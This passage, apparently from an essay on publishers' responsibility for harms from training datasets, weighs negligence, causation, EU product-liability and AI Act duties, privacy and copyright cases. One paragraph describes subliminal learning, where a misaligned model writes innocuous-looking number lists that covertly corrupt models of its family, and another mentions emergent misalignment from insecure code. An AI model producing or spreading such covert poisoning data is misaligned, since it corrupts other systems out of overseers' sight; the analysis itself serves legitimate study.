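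| Unbalanced but well-documented medical photographs | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Usually not, if the developer read the warning |
| Harmless-looking text that corrupts one family of models | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Dangerous pathogen data, posted openly | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The illegal images are the easiest case as long as the harm in question is in the data itself, because no premise clearly fails. That harm doesn't depend on any developer's choice, and LAION could easily have asked child-protection organisations for help before release.

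If the harm is new abuse images generated by a model, the premise about contribution is the weak point, because a model can also make such images by combining what it learned from legal pictures. The dataset as a whole may have contributed much more than the illegal pictures did. To blame LAION for that larger contribution, one would have to show that it should have foreseen that models could combine legal pictures this way, and that neither the developers' decision to train on pornography nor the offenders' crimes cancelled its share of the responsibility.

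The imagined hospital group's datasheet disclosed that its medical dataset had too few photographs of dark skin and warned against building an app that tells people whether to see a doctor. If a company reads the datasheet and builds the app anyway, the premise about the developer's choices fails on Hart and Honoré's account. Feinberg might be less forgiving of the hospital group, since developers are known to ignore warnings. Even then, the group could reasonably say it had done enough, because collecting thousands more photographs could take years and withholding the data would deprive careful users of it.

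The answer changes if the company downloaded a copy without the datasheet, because its choice was then poorly informed. The hospital's responsibility in that case depends on whether it could easily have put the warning in the files themselves. Whoever removed the datasheet before republishing the photographs probably deserves more blame than the hospital.

A publisher can't reliably foresee harm from the harmless-looking text. Suppose a model with a hidden fault writes lists of numbers that corrupt only models from the same family. Reading the lists reveals nothing. If there are ten popular families and the publisher fine-tunes a model from each of three chosen at random, it has only a 30% chance of including the affected family, and it would still have to test for the right kind of misbehaviour. Ignorance is therefore a good excuse, unless the publisher knew about subliminal learning and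 knew that a misaligned model had written the lists. In that case, it could have named the model in the datasheet with a single sentence.

Even in the pathogen case, where a terrorist freely, deliberately and knowingly uses a model to design a virus, the publisher can still be responsible. A laboratory restricts such data because somebody might do this, just as the decorator locks the door because there are thieves. The laboratory also has the expertise to recognise the danger, and the data is hard to get elsewhere. If it posts the data on a public website when it could have used a secure environment, all four premises hold. If it checks each applicant properly and one deceives it, the premise about reasonable precautions fails, and the laboratory deserves little or no blame.

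## When could a court or regulator hold a data publisher liable?

A publisher can deserve blame for a model's behaviour without owing anyone compensation. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have held a data publisher liable for what a stranger's model did. But few cases of any kind about harm from AI had reached the courts by July, according to 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). People have sued publishers over the contents of the datasets themselves, mostly for copyright infringement and misuse of personal data.

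### Negligence

Someone who has no contract with a publisher would most likely sue it for negligence. The claimant must show that the publisher owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss. Suppose a company trains an app on the imagined hospital group's skin photographs, very few of which show dark skin. The app misses a patient's melanoma, and the patient sues the hospital group.

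The patient must first show that they were owed a duty of care, and courts are reluctant to say that anyone owes a duty to an indefinite number of strangers. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a non-binding statement in July 2026 on how English law would handle harm from AI. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* summarises it. The taskforce thinks the developer of a narrow tool, such as one for reading medical scans, may owe patients a duty if it should have known that the tool's errors were likely, harmful and hard for a radiologist to spot. It thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses it couldn't foresee. By the same reasoning, Common Crawl would be less likely to owe a duty than the hospital group, because photographs labelled as cancerous or harmless have few uses other than detecting cancer.

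Soh (2023) makes the most direct argument for a duty on publishers in *Duties for datasets*. Training data largely determines how a system behaves, so Soh thinks placing duties only on the system's provider gives too little protection. A duty is more appropriate where the publisher intends the dataset for a risky context, actively influences what the resulting systems produce, and releases the data without safety restrictions or warnings. The hospital group meets the first two conditions, since models learn from its labels what cancer looks like, but not the third, because its datasheet contains a clear warning. Common Crawl probably meets neither of the first two. In *Data is the new gold*, Seah (2023) also applies the duty of care to datasets that contribute to bias or false answers in Singapore's financial services.

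One objection to Soh's second condition is that a publisher could escape the duty by doing less, for example by releasing its photographs without labels. The taskforce's statement has a similar problem, because it suggests that a developer who sends out safety updates is more likely to have taken on a duty. A&O Shearman replies that withholding an update is riskier, since a court might find a duty anyway and an injury becomes more likely. This reply works for datasets only if courts would also find a duty on other grounds.

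One such ground is that the defendant created a source of danger that someone else then misused. In *Begum v Maran* (2021), the English Court of Appeal thought it arguable that a shipbroker owed a duty of this kind after selling a ship for scrap, knowing it would probably go to a dangerous yard in Bangladesh. The taskforce expects such cases to be rare in AI, and rarest for general-purpose systems, whose makers it compares to knife manufacturers. A laboratory that openly posts data on what makes viruses spread among people would be in a weaker position than a knife manufacturer, because its data has far fewer innocent users and the possible harm is far greater.

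If there is a duty, the court asks which precautions were reasonable. American judges sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a defendant is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *L* is the size of the loss and *P* is how much the precaution lowers the probability of that loss. Suppose a missed cancer is a loss of $500,000. A warning that costs $300 to write and lowers the probability by 1 percentage point is worth $5,000, so leaving it out is negligent. Collecting thousands more photographs for $2 million, to lower the probability by 20 points, is worth only $100,000, so the hospital group doesn't have to do it.

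A publisher can't excuse a lack of warnings merely because most other publishers write none. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although few companies supplied radios at the time. But a court is unlikely to expect a publisher to forecast deception or sycophancy, because such forecasts are still wrong too often.

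Pasquale (2019), in *Data-Informed Duties in AI Development*, suggests that regulators' standards for collecting and using data could help judges decide what counts as reasonable care. But Pasquale focuses on firms that rely on faulty data, not on those who publish it.

### Why causation is the hardest element to prove

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. Suppose experts agree that the app misses 30% of melanomas on dark skin, and that it would have missed 20% if the photographs had been balanced. If the balanced version would also have caught every cancer that the real one catches, the probability that the imbalance caused this patient's missed diagnosis is

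(30 − 20) ÷ 30 = 33%.

A civil court normally requires a probability above 50% that the imbalance caused the missed cancer, so the patient loses even though the data clearly made the app worse. To win, the patient would have to show that the imbalance more than doubled the rate of missed cancers.

The patient's case is even harder to prove if the publisher's only fault was failing to warn. The patient must then also show that the company would have acted on a warning, and many developers ignore warnings. If there was an even chance that this company would have acted, the 33% falls to about 17%.

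These figures are also hard for the patient to get. Most developers don't disclose their training data, so the patient may not know which publisher to sue. The taskforce suggests that simulations comparing different inputs could serve as evidence. An expert could do this for a small image classifier by training several copies on each version of the data. Several are needed because the random seed alone can change a model's errors. For a large language model, this would cost more than almost any claim is worth. Finding bad text in the training data isn't enough either. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) points out that a model can produce harmful text without having trained on any single problematic document.

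English courts have sometimes relaxed the test. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed a cancer that could not be scientifically traced to any one employer's asbestos. The judges held it was enough that each employer had materially increased the risk. English courts have not yet applied this rule outside personal injury, so it might help the patient but not a rejected job applicant. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce's final statement also expands on a related approach, based on whether the defendant materially contributed to the damage.

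In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the claimants couldn't tell which company had made the drug that injured them. The California Supreme Court let them recover damages from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. That seems fair when every company sold the same drug. Datasets aren't interchangeable, though, so a web archive that supplies 76% of a model's training text doesn't necessarily contribute 76% of the risk.

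Causation is easier to prove for a small fine-tuning dataset, because an expert can fine-tune the same base model with and without it. Researchers made a similar comparison between models trained on insecure and secure code. In such a case, the main dispute would probably be about duty and foreseeability, especially if the harm came from emergent misalignment.

Negligence law also seldom compensates purely financial losses, such as the wages lost by an applicant whom a biased hiring tool rejects. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a foundation model behaves much like a human wrongdoer. For now, the applicant would do better to sue under discrimination law, which mainly covers employers and those who act for them. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an American judge let a claim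 proceed against a maker of hiring software because it had allegedly taken over part of the employers' screening. Someone who published a dataset of old job applications has not taken over any screening.

### Is a dataset a product?

A product liability claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. But American courts are unwilling to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose wild mushrooms to eat, and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them.

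Ten years earlier, in *Aetna v. Jeppesen*, the same court had treated a flight chart as a product. Jeppesen's chart showed the approach to Las Vegas from above and from the side. The two views appeared to have the same scale, but one covered five times the distance of the other, and a plane crashed. The judges in *Winter* compared such a chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the court upheld Jeppesen's liability for a chart based on a faulty government procedure, which suggests that publishers may be liable for errors in material they repackage from elsewhere.

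Nobody reads a training dataset or an aeronautical chart for its ideas. But a pilot uses a chart as it is, while a developer mixes a dataset with others and turns them into a model. A court might therefore treat labelled medical photographs as a product and a web archive as information. No court seems to have decided whether a training dataset is a product.

Even if a dataset is a product, American law normally holds a supplier of raw materials or components liable only if what it supplied was itself defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product and this made the product defective. In *In re TMJ Implants* (1996), for example, an appeals court ruled for DuPont, which had sold Teflon to a company whose jaw implants later broke down inside patients. The Teflon was unsuitable for jaw implants but not otherwise defective.

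The photographs with too few examples of dark skin are like the Teflon, because they are good for some purposes. Photographs with wrong diagnoses are more like contaminated flour, which is defective whatever the baker makes. Lists of numbers that corrupt only one family of models are hard to classify, because they are harmless in most products but the buyer can't see what is wrong with them.

The exception for substantial participation could affect a publisher that works closely with a developer. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother whose son had died by suicide sued Google and the maker of the chatbot he had used. A judge let her pursue Google as a component supplier, partly because it had allegedly helped integrate its models into the chatbot. The parties later agreed to settle, so the theory remains untested. The case also involved a model supplier, which is closer to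 the final product than a data supplier.

### The new European directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends product liability in the European Union to software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so no court has interpreted it yet. Member states must implement it in national law by the same date. Germany's parliament passed its implementing law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

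Training data is probably not a product under the directive. Its explanatory introduction states that "information is not, however, to be considered a product". The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024), concludes that the directive excludes digital data other than software, apart from files that control machines such as 3D printers. The EU's highest court reached a similar result under the old directive in *Krone* (2021). It held that a newspaper was not a defective product just because it had wrongly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes.

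The maker of a defective component can be liable too, and the definition of a component is much wider. It includes physical and intangible items, raw materials and related services, as long as they are built into a product or connected with it. There are three textual arguments for including training data:

- A dataset is an intangible item, and calling it a raw material for a model is natural.
- The directive gives a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of a related service, so a supply of data can be a component.
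- A component must itself be a product if somebody integrates it outside the control of the finished product's manufacturer. This implies that other components needn't be products, and a developer who trains its own model controls what goes into it.

However, training may not count as integration, because a trained model contains weights and not the dataset. Once trained, a model no longer needs its training data, unlike the navigation system, which needs traffic data while it is running. The directive also defines a manufacturer as someone who makes a product, so a data publisher may not qualify. And if every dataset were a component, the exclusion of information would have little effect. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* suggests that *Krone* may not protect AI companies, because that case was about a product and not a component. This argument is stronger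 for models, which run inside the finished product, than for the data used to train them.

Many publishers would avoid liability even if training data counted as a component. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This exclusion doesn't mention data, but a manufacturer isn't liable for something it never placed on the market, which requires commercial supply. A university or charity that gives data away is therefore probably not liable, and the company that builds the data into a product is liable instead. A company that publishes a free dataset to promote its paid services is more likely to be liable, because free supply can still be commercial.

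Liability under the directive also depends on the type of harm. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination on its own. The patient with the missed melanoma could therefore claim compensation under the directive, but the rejected job applicant could not.

If a commercial publisher's data did count as a component, its datasheet would help it less than in a negligence case. Under the directive, a manufacturer can't make a defective product safe just by listing its possible side effects. It has a defence if no one could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge available at the time. Before researchers described subliminal learning in 2025, this defence would probably have protected someone who published number lists from a misaligned model. It would now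 be much harder to rely on, because the test is based on the available knowledge, whether or not the publisher had read it. Member states may abolish this defence for certain products.

The directive makes causation easier to prove, though mainly against developers. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect probably existed or probably caused the damage, and the court must then presume that it did unless the defendant proves otherwise. The claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works. But this presumption is about the finished product, and a claimant who sues the maker of a component must also show that the component made the product defective. The directive contains no express presumption about that. Since the developer is also liable for defective components, most claimants would have little reason to sue the publisher.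 A developer that pays damages might try to recover some of the money from the publisher, if national law allows it.

The directive doesn't affect English law, which is narrower. The taskforce expects strict liability for AI to apply mostly where the AI is part of a physical product, such as a self-driving car.

### Regulators

A regulator can act before anyone is hurt. The EU's AI Act includes duties about training data, but most of them apply to companies that provide AI systems or models. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment adopted in 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk systems, a category that includes hiring tools. The new dates in the table come from The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

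| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | Use training data that is relevant and sufficiently representative, and examine it for bias | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
| 25(4) | Providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers | Agree in writing what information and help the supplier will give | The same dates |
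| 53(1)(d) | Providers of general-purpose models | Publish a summary of the content used for training | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models released before then |

Only Article 25(4) applies directly to suppliers, and it exempts those who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Open Future's *AI Act fails to set meaningful dataset transparency standards* (2024) quotes a passage from a 2024 draft of the Act that counts data among such components, so an openly licensed dataset is probably exempt. A licence that forbids certain uses might not qualify as open, so a publisher that adds restrictions for safety could lose the exemption. A company that sells medical images to a developer of high-risk systems may need a written agreement. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) recommends that authorities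 coordinate on templates for these agreements. Open Future also explains that the technical documentation of a high-risk system must include datasheets on its training data. The Act only encourages datasheets for other open-source AI, except general-purpose models.

The AI Act could also affect claims for compensation. The law firm Freshfields argues that the Act's rules on training data help define the safety that people can expect under the new directive. A developer that trains a high-risk system on unrepresentative data might then be supplying a defective product, even if the fault came from a published dataset. Careful developers would have a reason to ask publishers for better information and to avoid datasets that lack it.

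Cohen observes in *Public Utility for What?* that American and European initiatives have concentrated on models and their uses, although some of the most persistent problems involve datasets. Recent American bills follow the same pattern. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. California has likewise sued a model developer, OpenAI, in a case that *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes as a test of whether providers and deployers can be held to account.

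### Illegal images and personal data

Publishers are more exposed to claims about harm in the data, because nobody has to prove anything about a model. Possessing or distributing child sexual abuse images is a serious crime in most countries. American federal law requires the person to have acted knowingly, so a publisher that is unaware of such images in its dataset has a defence, but it loses that defence if it keeps distributing them after somebody reports them. LAION took its dataset offline before the Stanford findings appeared. Courts can treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, so refusing to look isn't safe either. LAION distributed links rather than pictures, and no court appears to have decided how the criminal law applies to a dataset of links.

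Data protection law covers much more material. In *Building Legal Datasets*, Soh (2021) warned dataset builders that more and more of these laws apply across national borders. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a publisher that decides to collect and release personal data needs a legal basis, even if the data was already on the public web. The GDPR makes some exceptions for research. People can claim compensation for violations, and regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

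The GDPR also includes a duty that continues after release. A publisher that has made someone's data public and must erase it has to take reasonable steps to tell others using the data that the person wants links and copies deleted. This is much easier for a publisher that knows its users, as UK Biobank does, than for one that allowed anonymous downloads. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept a public notice as enough.

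The best-known privacy dispute over a published AI dataset arose under a biometric privacy law. In 2019, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a collection of about a million Flickr photographs with measurements of the faces in them, to help make face recognition fairer. Illinois residents sued IBM under a state law that requires companies to get consent before collecting such measurements. Plaintiffs can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, without proving any further injury. In 2020, a federal judge allowed most of the claims to go ahead, but no court appears to have held IBM liable in the case.

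Microsoft and Amazon, which had downloaded the dataset, won related cases in 2022 because the relevant events had not taken place mainly in Illinois. This left the publisher in a worse legal position than two of the companies that used its data. A publisher can also create one legal risk while trying to reduce another, since measuring faces is an obvious way to check whether a dataset represents different groups.

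### Copyright

Copyright is the most common reason for suing a data publisher. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) explains that a dataset containing copies of protected works may itself infringe copyright, so there is usually no need to blame its creators for what others do with it. The creators could also be liable for someone else's infringement if, for example, they supplied data for a model that they knew people would use for blatant copying.

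LAION has so far won the leading European case. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued it for downloading one of his pictures to check whether it matched its caption. In 2024, a court in Hamburg ruled that an exception for scientific text and data mining covered the download. A higher court in Hamburg rejected his appeal in December 2025 but allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The rulings concern the copy LAION made while building its dataset. They don't settle whether developers may train on the listed pictures, or who is responsible for what their models generate.

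Publishers who sell data have fewer excuses. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports that The New York Times and a group of regional newspapers have accused Brave, a browser and search company, of scraping news articles and selling them to leading AI companies for training. If the accusation is true, Brave can hardly argue that it didn't know what its customers wanted the articles for. Courts have ruled more often on developers than on data publishers, as in the decision against a defunct legal research company described in Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

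A lawsuit against Stanford University comes closest to holding a publisher liable for what others did with its data. EVOX Productions, a company that licenses photographs of cars, says that Stanford researchers collected its pictures from the web and posted 11,364 of them in one dataset and 225 in another. In its *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), EVOX accuses Stanford of infringing copyright itself and of contributing to infringement by everyone who downloaded the pictures. EVOX alleges that Stanford knew that sites such as Kaggle were offering copies and did nothing, although it could have protected the files with a password or disabled the link. EVOX also names Sighthound, a company that used the data to improve software for recognising vehicles.

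The claim about other people's copying became harder to win in March 2026, when the US Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, because it kept serving customers it knew were sharing music illegally. The court held that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended it, either by encouraging it or by offering a service designed for it. Knowing about it isn't enough. EVOX argues that Stanford distributed the pictures only so that others would copy them. But EVOX also says in its complaint that Stanford shared them so other researchers could check its work, which makes intent harder to show.

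Stanford denies liability. It argues that copying for academic research was fair use, an American exception to copyright, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Was ImageNet offered illegally?* (2026). The same site reports that Stanford now also wants to argue that EVOX sued too late, and that EVOX has separately sued Hugging Face and ByteDance. Even if EVOX wins against Stanford, the judgment will be about copied photographs, and the damages won't depend on how accurately Sighthound's software identified cars.
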